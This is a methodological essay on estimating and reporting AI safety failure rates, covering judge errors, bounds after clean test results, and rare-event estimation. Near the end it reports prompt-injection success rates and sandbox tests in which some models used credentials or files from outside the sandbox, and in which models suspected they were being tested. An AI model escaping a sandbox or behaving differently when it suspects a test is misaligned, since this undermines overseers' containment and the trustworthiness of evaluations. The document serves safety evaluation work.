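Even a very good judge can badly inflate a best-of-K rate. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, a test with 100 harmless outputs has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of being counted as a failure. If the judge wrongly flags 1%, the chance is 63%. Even at 0.1%, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts per request would almost certainly be counted as succeeding on every request, even if all the outputs were harmless.

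A judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a judge that wrongly flags one refusal of a request will probably flag similar ones. False failures can therefore accumulate much more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if the errors were independent. Suppose the average FPR is 0.1% because the judge wrongly flags 10% of the outputs for one request in a hundred and none for the others. Then only about 1% of the tests become false failures after 100 attempts.

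The evaluator should therefore measure the judge's errors on whole tests. If the measured best-of-100 rate is 30%, and the judge wrongly counts 9.5% of the tests without a real failure and correctly counts every test with one, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 23%. This correction works less well for a search that stops at the first failure the judge reports, because a false failure ends the search and may prevent it from finding a real one.

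### Multiplying by precision

Some researchers correct a rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does. This takes less labeling because only flagged outputs need labels. For a one-shot rate, the correction removes false failures but doesn't add back missed ones, so the result is the true rate multiplied by the judge's true positive rate (TPR).

The loss is small in the 1% example, where 5.85% × 0.154 is 0.9%, but it is much larger for a judge that misses many failures. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of eight judges, the HarmBench classifier flagged 33 of 1,040 outputs, 27 of them correctly. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision gives 2.6%, but the human annotator's rate was 4.6%.

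Multiplying a best-of-K rate by the judge's precision can also remove real successes. Suppose 60% of requests have at least one flagged output, and 20% of flagged outputs are real failures. Multiplying gives 12%. But if each of those requests has ten flagged outputs and the judge's errors are independent, at least one of the ten is real with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the corrected rate is 54%. If the judge is instead either right about all ten or wrong about all ten for each request, 12% is correct. You can't tell from precision alone which case is closer to the truth.

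*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) estimates how many of the judge's reported successes remain after this kind of correction, and discusses the correction's limits. The corrected rate is too low on average, both because it leaves out failures the judge missed and because the precision is uncertain. In the example with ten flagged outputs, a precision of 20% gives an 89% chance that at least one is a real failure. If the evaluator's estimate of the precision is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the calculated chance averages only 81%. Even so, the paper doesn't treat the corrected rate as a guaranteed lower bound, since precision may differ between requests and errors may be correlated.

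For one pairing of attack and target model, the judge flagged 65 outputs, and the researchers labelled all of them. This lowered the measured attack success rate from 36.7% to 11.7%. With so few flagged outputs, checking every one is simpler than estimating the judge's precision.

### Checking flagged and unflagged outputs

A better procedure is to draw one random sample from the flagged outputs and another from the unflagged ones. People label both, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts. The corrected rate is then

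share flagged × share of these that are real failures + share unflagged × share of these that are real failures.

Chen and colleagues' theory supports this approach. Their most efficient estimator also replaces each of the judge's verdicts with the share of real failures among hand-labelled outputs that got the same verdict. When verdicts are yes or no, PPI++ is equivalent to this estimator in large samples.

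In this invented example, the judge flags 10% of the outputs of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged by the judge | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 |
| Real failures in 200 flagged outputs | 120 (60%) | 180 (90%) |
| Real failures in 500 unflagged outputs | 10 (2%) | 15 (3%) |
| Observed rate × precision | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Corrected rate | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| 95% margin, percentage points | 1.3 | 1.4 |

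The corrected rates differ by 3.9 points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points, although the judge's uncorrected rates for the two models were equal. For model A, labelling 700 outputs chosen at random from all 10,000 would have given a margin of error of 2.0 points instead of 1.3.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs. The ten failures found among 500 represent about 180 in the full set, so each one changes the estimate by 18 outputs.

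Evaluators should repeat the check for each model and each test generator they compare. If several outputs come from the same prompt, they are not independent, and the margins above would be too small. Fiedler calculates intervals with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and repeats the whole calculation on each. An evaluator can account for the dependence by resampling whole prompts along with the hand labels.

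The samples must be random within each group, or the evaluator must know how they differ from random ones. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes a 240-item audit that deliberately included extra cases on which automatic judges disagreed. This is a good way to study difficult outputs, but as the paper warns, the shares in the sample don't estimate the attack success rate.

Error rates from such a sample can be just as misleading. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) counted 1,535 of 41,944 responses (3.7%) as harmful. In its hand-checked sample of about 1,050 responses (a size implied by the agreement figures), the judge flagged 163 (16%), and its false positive rate against one annotator's labels was about 7%. The same judge seems to have labelled the full collection. If so, its false positive rate there must have been below 7%, since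 it flagged only 3.7% of all responses.

In the same study, the corrected failure rate would depend heavily on which annotator's labels the evaluator used. One annotator marked 161 of the sampled responses as harmful and the other only 103. Of the judge's 163 harmful verdicts, about 85% were right according to the first annotator and 58% according to the second. More labels wouldn't remove this difference, so the annotators need to agree on how to apply the criterion before the evaluator uses their labels to correct the rate.

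## What zero or very few failures can show

An evaluator who tests a well-trained model may find only one or two failures, or none. An observed failure rate of 0% supports a much weaker claim after five tests than after 5,000.

### The upper bound after a clean result

If a model fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is just 5%:

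upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After no failures in 520 tests, the bound is 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. A model that fails that often would still pass all 520 tests one time in twenty. After no failures in five runs, which is the baseline that the AutoElicit study used, the bound is 45%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 60% here, so the exact formula is better for small samples.)

The 3 in the shortcut becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so one failure in 520 tests gives an upper bound of 0.9%.

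Such small counts can hide a real difference between two models. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a filter to keep injuries out of machine-written stories. Of 2,447 test passages that contained an injury, the filter missed two before the researchers trained it on attackers' examples and two afterwards. The 95% interval for two misses runs from about 0.01% to 0.30%, so the true miss rate could have changed several-fold without changing the count. But contractors with a search tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a new miss before the extra training and 26 minutes after it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest using the difficulty of finding a failure as a proxy for very low failure rates, which are hard to measure. The proxy can rank two versions of a system, but nobody knows how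 to convert search time into a failure rate.

### Related prompts and repeated outputs

The 3/n bound is too low if the tests are related. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. A common correction replaces n with an effective number of tests,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Kaur points out that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure probability. For 520 prompts in 52 families of ten, with no failures, the two methods give these bounds:

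| Correlation within families | Effective number of tests | Bound from that number | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

When no answer fails, the evaluator can't estimate the correlation within prompt families from the results, because every answer got the same label. They could estimate it from a weaker model that fails on some of the prompts, or cautiously count each family as one test.

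Repeated outputs from one prompt cause the same problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, describes a test with 328 prompts and five outputs per prompt. On four prompts, the model gave at least one response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive single responses, and the card doesn't give the number of the 1,640 responses that scored this way. The number could be anywhere from four to 20, or 0.2% to 1.2%.

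To calculate an interval clustered by prompt, an evaluator finds the share of outputs that fail for each prompt and averages these shares. The standard error is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Suppose a test has 200 prompts with ten outputs each, and five prompts fail eight times out of ten while the others never fail. The failure rate is 40 in 2,000, or 2%. Treating all 2,000 outputs as independent gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but clustering by prompt gives 1.7 points. Even the clustered margin is rough, because only five prompts fail. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts gives an interval from 0.4% to 4.0%.

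Neither method works when there are no failures, because both give an interval of zero width. The evaluator can instead count each prompt as one test, which fails if any of its ten outputs fails. With no failures on 200 prompts, the upper bound on the best-of-ten rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. This also bounds the one-shot rate, which can't be higher. Counting all 2,000 outputs separately would give a bound of 3/2,000, or 0.15%, but that bound is valid only for the average failure rate on these 200 prompts, not for other prompts of the same kind.

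### How much a clean result should change a belief

An upper bound doesn't tell a developer how much safer to consider the model. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate p and an acceptable rate r·p, where r is less than 1. A clean result on n independent tests multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − r·p)]^n.

Suppose the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the developer initially considers them equally likely. After 520 clean tests, Λ₀ is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. With the rates of 0.1% and 0.05% from the earlier example, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 43%, because failures are so rare at both rates that a clean result hardly distinguishes them.

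Solving for n gives the number of clean tests needed to multiply the odds by some target factor τ:

n ≈ −ln(τ) / (p(1 − r)).

With r at one half, cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458 tests without a failure if p is 1%, but 46,049 if p is 0.01%. Kaur also derives τ from how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should want the odds to fall to 1 to 100. That takes 915 tests without a failure if p is 1%, and 92,097 if p is 0.01%.

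Any real budget therefore limits how much a clean result can change the odds. Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling, and assumes that no benchmark can have more than 100,000 independent tests. Then a clean result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

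A single failure in n tests multiplies the odds by

Λ₁ = (1/r) · [(1 − p) / (1 − r·p)]^(n − 1).

The table compares the two results for 520 tests, again with the acceptable rate at half the elevated one:

| Elevated rate | Clean result favours | One failure favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Acceptable rate, 13.7 to 1 | Acceptable rate, 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.5% | Acceptable rate, 3.7 to 1 | Acceptable rate, 1.8 to 1 |
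| 0.13% | Acceptable rate, 1.4 to 1 | Elevated rate, 1.4 to 1 |
| 0.1% | Acceptable rate, 1.3 to 1 | Elevated rate, 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% | Acceptable rate, 1.03 to 1 | Elevated rate, 1.95 to 1 |

Zero failures and one failure are equally strong evidence at an elevated rate of about 0.13%. One failure is stronger evidence below that rate, and zero failures is stronger above it, which Kaur presents as a defence of benchmarks. The defence is sound but easy to misread, because above about 0.27% finding only one failure is also reassuring. At 1%, for example, the developer would expect about five.

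The crossing point depends heavily on how far apart the hypotheses are. It rises to about 0.45% if the acceptable rate is a hundredth of the elevated one instead of half. The limit of 100,000 tests is also a choice, and automated testing can probably go somewhat beyond it, since OpenAI's deployment simulation used about 1.3 million conversations.

Kaur assumes that tests are independent, that the scoring rule is fixed and that test prompts represent real use. The failure rates come from rough published estimates. Kaur is the paper's only author and works at the research group of APIsec, a security company. That matters little for the formulas, which anyone can check and which Kaur says mostly follow from a result published in 1983, but it matters more for judgements such as what size of benchmark is feasible.

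### Searches that find nothing

The same reasoning applies to a search, with one complete search as the test. Let q₁ be the probability that the search finds harm in an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it does so in an acceptable one. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur compares two hypothetical searches that both succeed against 90% of unsafe models:

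| Success on unsafe models | Success on acceptable models | One clean search divides the odds by | Five clean searches divide them by | One successful search multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 59,049 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 1.06 |

Five clean results from the second search are weaker evidence than one clean result from the first. Someone who read only the 90% success rate could not tell the two searches apart.

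The figure of 59,049 is hard to believe because it requires five independent searches. An attacker who tries 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last answer has run only one search. Kaur would count a second search only if it starts over with a different operator or random seed. Even then, two runs of the same tool probably have the same blind spots. If the tool misses the same unsafe models every time, the odds fall by a factor of nine at most, however many times it runs.

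To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour, for instance because researchers trained it to. The evaluator runs the whole search on the control several times and counts how often the search succeeds. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. A control can reveal that a search is weak. In Bloom's tests, for example, GPT-5 barely brought out a planted quirk, so a clean result from that version of the test would have been poor evidence that a model lacks the quirk.

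A few runs on the control give only a rough estimate of q₁. Nine successes in ten runs, for example, give a 95% interval from about 55% to nearly 100%. If q₁ is 55% and q₀ is 10%, a clean search only halves the odds. The evaluator also has to estimate q₀ by running the search on models believed to be acceptable, which is harder because someone has to decide which models are acceptable. A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than a natural one, particularly if the target detects that it is being tested and the control doesn't.

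### Estimating failures without observing them

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate failure rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling. Some deal with rare outputs from a given prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows that checking a single output per prompt can miss many failures. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

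To avoid generating 10,000 outputs each time, the researchers used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity, sampled outputs from this version, and weighted each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 200 of 500 outputs from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 4,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated failure rate is (200/4,000)/500, or 0.01%. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 outputs to find one such failure. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

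An estimate for one prompt may not apply to a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to get past the target's safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect of rewording, but a user who rephrases a refused question does something similar.

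*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. The models were tiny, with one to four layers, so Wu and Hilton could find the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. These probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method had only 65,536 model calls to estimate them. Importance sampling searched for inputs that produce the token and reweighted them. Extrapolation fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extended it to rarer outcomes. Importance sampling did best, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it might work even when no search can find an input that causes the failure.

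A later test makes the ranking less clear. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. The original comparison had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. The main extrapolation method tended to overestimate because it treats parts of the model's activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. If underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the main extrapolation method could score better because of its upward bias. A safety team may well prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate, but the evidence still comes only from tiny models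 and single tokens.

Their method splits a rare event into more common steps. If 10% of inputs reach some level of risk, 10% of those reach a higher level, and so on, five steps are enough to estimate a probability of one in 100,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate and no access to the models' internals. The paper measures excessively long answers from those two models, and also highly repetitive ones from open-weight models. The prompts are randomly generated sequences of tokens from another model's vocabulary, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't show how often real users would get such answers.

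Forecasting takes less compute because it extends a trend instead of searching for the failures themselves. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, described earlier, fits a line to the ten riskiest queries in a small evaluation set. Jones and colleagues report that, across all their settings for one type of misuse forecast, the predicted highest risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They tested deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set.

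The forecasts did worse on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that a model would begin its answer to a WildChat prompt marked as toxic with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

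They attribute such errors partly to the shape of the trend, which may curve upwards beyond the evaluation set, and partly to rare kinds of input. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially risky kind, an evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million queries would contain about 100. A trend fitted to the other queries cannot predict how the model will respond to those. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning models to make their worst failures easier to forecast, which worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters. For existing models, it seems safer to treat a high forecast as a warning than a low one as reassurance.

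Developers can also check some forecasts after release, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* recommends. If a behaviour never appears in 100,000 independent resampled replies, its rate should be below about 0.003%, so a million similar replies after release should contain no more than about 30 cases. A much higher count would mean the test conversations were unrepresentative or the judge had missed failures.

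### The judge's false positive rate as a floor

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. If the true failure rate is 0.001%, a million outputs contain ten real failures. The judge flags nine of them, along with about 1,000 harmless outputs. The observed rate would be almost the same if the model never failed.

Subtracting the expected number of false failures doesn't solve this, because the evaluator would need about 38 million hand-labelled harmless outputs to know the false positive rate to within 0.001 percentage points. Running more tests doesn't help either, since even a perfectly safe model would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tests without being flagged. In practice, an evaluator relying only on the judge therefore can't show that a model's failure rate is lower than the judge's false positive rate.

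Checking every flagged output by hand lowers the floor to the checkers' own error rate. In this example, that means labeling about 1,000 outputs, which is feasible. But it can't find failures the judge missed, and these also weaken a result of no flagged outputs. If a judge catches only 56% of failures, as the HarmBench classifier did in Wan and colleagues' comparison, no flagged outputs in 520 tests gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.0% instead of 0.57%.

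Methods for estimating rare failures are especially sensitive to false failures. In the importance sampling example above, each real failure had a weight of 1/4,000. A refusal that the judge mistakes for a failure could have a weight of 1 or more, because the original model is more likely to refuse than the unsafe version. One such mistake among 500 outputs would add at least 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, when the true rate is 0.01%.

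False failures can also accumulate when a model produces 10,000 outputs per request. On Olmo 3 7B, the judge that Angell and colleagues used flagged at least one output for only 17.9% of requests, so false failures can't have affected more than that share. The judge may have been less reliable on Llama 3.1 8B, so an evaluator would have to read a sample of the flagged outputs before accepting the 74.0% figure for that model.

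## Reporting failure rates so that studies can be compared

Readers can correct another evaluator's failure rate only if the study reports enough information. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that it is often infeasible to repair a bad comparison afterwards unless the evaluator logged the experiment in great detail. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because reanalysing existing logs was not enough.

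Most published results omit basic settings needed to rerun the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% on average. The collection includes capability tests. It also draws partly on leaderboards, so some of the missing settings may exist in papers or documents that it doesn't cover.

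### A report form

Each field in this form records either a choice that can change a failure rate or a number that a reader needs to check the rate. The last column shows example entries for an invented study of a shopping assistant.

| Field | Why a reader needs it | Entry in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and estimand | Shows which other rates measure the same thing | Chance that one reply to a request for help with fraud gives workable help, when the user makes no attack |
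| Source and selection of tests | Selecting on the target's own answers biases the rate | A named language model wrote 600 requests. Raters removed 150 as harmless and a filter removed 50 near-duplicates, all before the target saw any |
| Discarded versions | Revising tests until the model fails inflates the rate | Two earlier sets of instructions for the generator, with pilot rates of 3% and 5% |
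| Target model and prompt | Filters, tools and instructions change the answers | Dated model version, full system prompt, no tools, product filters on, temperature 1.0, at most 2,000 tokens |
| Attempts and aggregation | Separates one-shot from best-of-K rates | Ten outputs for each of 400 requests, one-shot rate |
| Criterion | Lets readers dispute individual labels | The reply contains steps that would help someone commit the fraud and would work |
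| Judge and cutoff | Both can change the rate on identical outputs | Dated judge version, full judge prompt, scores from 1 to 10, cutoff of 7 fixed on pilot outputs |
| Human check | Allows a correction | Two fraud investigators found 150 real failures in 200 random flagged outputs and four in 400 random unflagged ones |
| Raw counts | Allow readers to recalculate everything else | 320 of 4,000 outputs flagged, at least one flagged output for 120 of 400 requests |
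| Rates and interval | Separate the judge's result from the best estimate | 8.0% uncorrected, 6.9% corrected, 95% interval from 5.4% to 8.5% |
| Released material | Allows others to judge the outputs again | All scores and human labels public, outputs available to vetted researchers |

The corrected rate is 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.01, or 6.9%. The interval assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the verdicts on outputs from the same request, and includes the uncertainty from the human check. These entries also imply that the judge caught about 87% of real failures and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless outputs. If the study had covered two models or two test generators, the investigators would have needed to check a sample from each combination.

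The claim should mention what the tests leave out. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed mention what they leave out. They also recommend calling the result an "observed frequency" instead of a "probability", because readers may take a probability to apply outside the test.

Evaluators may leave out the pilot rates for discarded versions because they think of those versions as debugging. Here the pilot results show that the rate rose from 3% to 8% as the instructions changed, so a reader might suspect that someone was looking for a higher number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from ten governments, recommends that evaluators who revise a test record what they changed, why they changed it, and how the results differed.

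A failure rate reported for one model may include another model's answers. When the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, replies instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Capability testers had the same problem with the earlier Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how one company included the replacement's answers in Fable's score, while another published one score with those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Safety evaluators also have to choose whether to include the replacement's answers. The failure rate of the whole system is more relevant to users, while the rate without filters is more relevant to someone worried that an attacker will get around them.

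Reporting a failure rate for only one number of attempts can also leave out a lot, because readers may not be able to work out the rate for more attempts from it. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

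### Two sets of recommendations

Chouldechova and colleagues and Wan and colleagues each end their papers with four recommendations, which fit together fairly well:

| Topic | Chouldechova and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Define the goals, conditions and criterion precisely | Describe the criterion, including the roles of compliance and harmful consequences |
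| Test prompts | Check that complying with each one would meet the criterion | |
| Choice of judge | | Choose one whose criterion fits the study |
| Accuracy of the judge | Report it separately for each target and attack method, as appropriate | Check a small labelled sample where possible, and note the annotators' expertise |
| Judge settings | | Report the prompt, model version and cutoff |
| Comparisons | Define estimands that can be compared, and correct for unequal judge errors | Consider reporting results under more than one judge |

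Both recommend that researchers write down what counts as harm before relying on a judge, and that they compare the judge with people. They differ most on what to do when a judge may favour one model. Adding a second judge takes little work, but it may not reveal the problem. Six of the eight judges that Wan and colleagues tested put the two Llama models within one point of each other, and the other two ranked them in opposite orders. A researcher who picked two of these judges could therefore have found that they agreed or that they contradicted each other, and a contradiction wouldn't have shown which judge was wrong. Human labels for each model would have shown this, but producing them would have meant reading several hundred outputs.

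Neither list includes confidence intervals. Chouldechova and colleagues say they are concerned more with systematic errors than with sampling variation. That focus is reasonable for a position paper, but a checklist should also cover sampling variation. The lists also omit discarded tests, the full target prompt and the outputs themselves, although Wan and colleagues are releasing their own outputs, judge verdicts and human labels.

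### Comparing two published studies

When several organisations report the same metric for the same model, their results often disagree. Reuel and colleagues found differences above their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of such results. The threshold does not depend on sample size, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

To compare two studies, an evaluator first writes out both estimands and removes any tests that don't fit the estimand they share. The evaluator then runs the same judge on all the stored outputs, has people check a sample from each study, and recalculates both rates at the same number of attempts. If one study kept only one output per request, the comparison has to use single-attempt rates, because one output isn't enough to calculate a best-of-ten rate.

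Suppose study A reports a failure rate of 42% for one model and study B reports 12% for another. Both send 200 requests for help with fraud, split equally among the same five kinds, with no system prompt and the same temperature. Study A samples ten outputs per request and counts the request as a failure if a refusal filter classifies any of them as a non-refusal. Study B samples one output per request and uses a language model to judge it.

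| Step | Study A | Study B | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 84 of 200 (42.0%) | 24 of 200 (12.0%) | 30.0 |
| Remove 20 harmless requests from A | 66 of 180 (36.7%) | 24 of 200 (12.0%) | 24.7 |
| Use one judge for all outputs | 54 of 180 (30.0%) | 20 of 200 (10.0%) | 20.0 |
| Count single outputs | 234 of 1,800 (13.0%) | 20 of 200 (10.0%) | 3.0 |
| Correct for judge errors | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.3 |

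For the last row, people checked a sample of study A's outputs and found that 80% of the flagged ones and 1% of the unflagged ones were real failures. They read all 200 outputs from study B and found that the judge had flagged three harmless outputs and missed three real failures, so these errors cancel out. The remaining gap of 1.3 points has a margin of error of roughly five points, so either model could be the safer one. Changing the order of the steps would change how much each one contributes, but not the final row.

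Re-judging outputs can't make two failure rates comparable if the evaluators discarded the outputs, or if one set of tests came from a search against one of the two models. In those cases, it is better not to compare the rates. Two developers' documents from spring 2026 are an example. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, Anthropic gave prompt-injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave a robustness score, where higher is better, for known attacks on one part of its product. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 100% would give what looks like an attack success rate, but the attacks and the product surfaces would still differ. A fair comparison would require new tests on both models.

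### Crossed designs

Evaluators planning a new study can avoid relying on one arbitrary setup by using a crossed design, which tests every combination of several choices. Two test generators, two target prompts and two judges give eight failure rates per model. Both judges can score the same outputs, so adding a judge takes much less work than adding a generator or a target prompt.

In this invented example, each rate comes from 1,000 tests:

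| Generator and target prompt | Model A, judge 1 | Model A, judge 2 | Model B, judge 1 | Model B, judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no system prompt | 4% | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| People, product's system prompt | 2% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Language model, no system prompt | 12% | 17% | 21% | 29% |
| Language model, product's system prompt | 7% | 10% | 13% | 18% |

Model B's odds of failing are about twice model A's in every setup, with odds ratios between 1.9 and 2.1. Across setups, model A's failure rate ranges from 2% to 17% and model B's from 4% to 29%, and these ranges overlap so much that on their own they could hide the difference between the models. The evaluator can therefore report both ranges together with the odds ratio. The same table shows that using the language-model generator instead of people roughly triples the odds of failure, adding the product's system prompt roughly halves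 them, and using the second judge raises them by about half.

Real odds ratios would vary more than this. With 20 failures in 1,000 tests for one model and 40 for the other, chance alone gives the ratio a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 3.5. A single statistical model fitted to all the results makes better use of the data than eight separate comparisons. NIST has tried one suitable family on benchmark results, generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation comes from different sources.

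A range from a crossed design covers only the setups that the evaluator included, so it is also not a confidence interval. One bad judge can widen it a lot. If human labels show that a judge misses most failures, the evaluator should drop that judge from the main result and say so. If the odds ratio is above 1 with one accurate judge and below 1 with another, the comparison depends on the criterion, and an average would hide that.

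Wan and colleagues ran a partly crossed experiment with two attacks, two models and eight judges. The attack on the model's internals succeeded far more often than the one that adds text to the prompt under every judge's scoring. The gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge and model, so the ranking of the attacks is much better established than the size of the difference.

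### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, give unusually detailed results for prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated attack success rates by product surface, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, the success rate without safeguards was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% after 200. These separate figures are much more useful than one average to someone choosing how to deploy the model.

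Anthropic also discloses some differences between tested models and released products. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that tests of coding and computer-use agents ran without the additional safeguards used in production, and that a simulated influence campaign used a variant with reduced safety training. For Opus 5, Anthropic compared results on its website with results from its API without a system prompt, and found that safety instructions in the website's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. The Anthropic card for Mythos 5.1 describes a similar improvement in single-turn and longer conversations. Because the system prompt affects the results, readers need its exact text to repeat the test.

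Readers can read too much into a number even when it comes from a detailed card. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%. But attackers choose their methods after a release, so it is doubtful that the scenarios are typical, and the article's word "solved" goes well beyond what 129 scenarios can support.

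Studies increasingly also need to report how often a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop may be a real improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Reporting the suspicion rate for these scenarios beside each escape rate would at least let readers see whether the two moved together. Opus 5.5 had an escape rate of 3.3%, but the 0.2-point difference from Mythos 5.2 is only about four scenarios and doesn't show which model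 is safer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on fixed jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks, simulated deployment, and external evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) had a section on multi-turn jailbreaks but no separate one on fixed jailbreaks. Developers have good reasons to retire an old test, especially one that every model passes, but to follow a trend, readers need developers to announce the change and run the old and new tests side by side once.

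OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, discloses that OpenAI adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. This is useful, but a reader would also want to know whether the final results come from the same tests that prompted the adjustment or from new ones.

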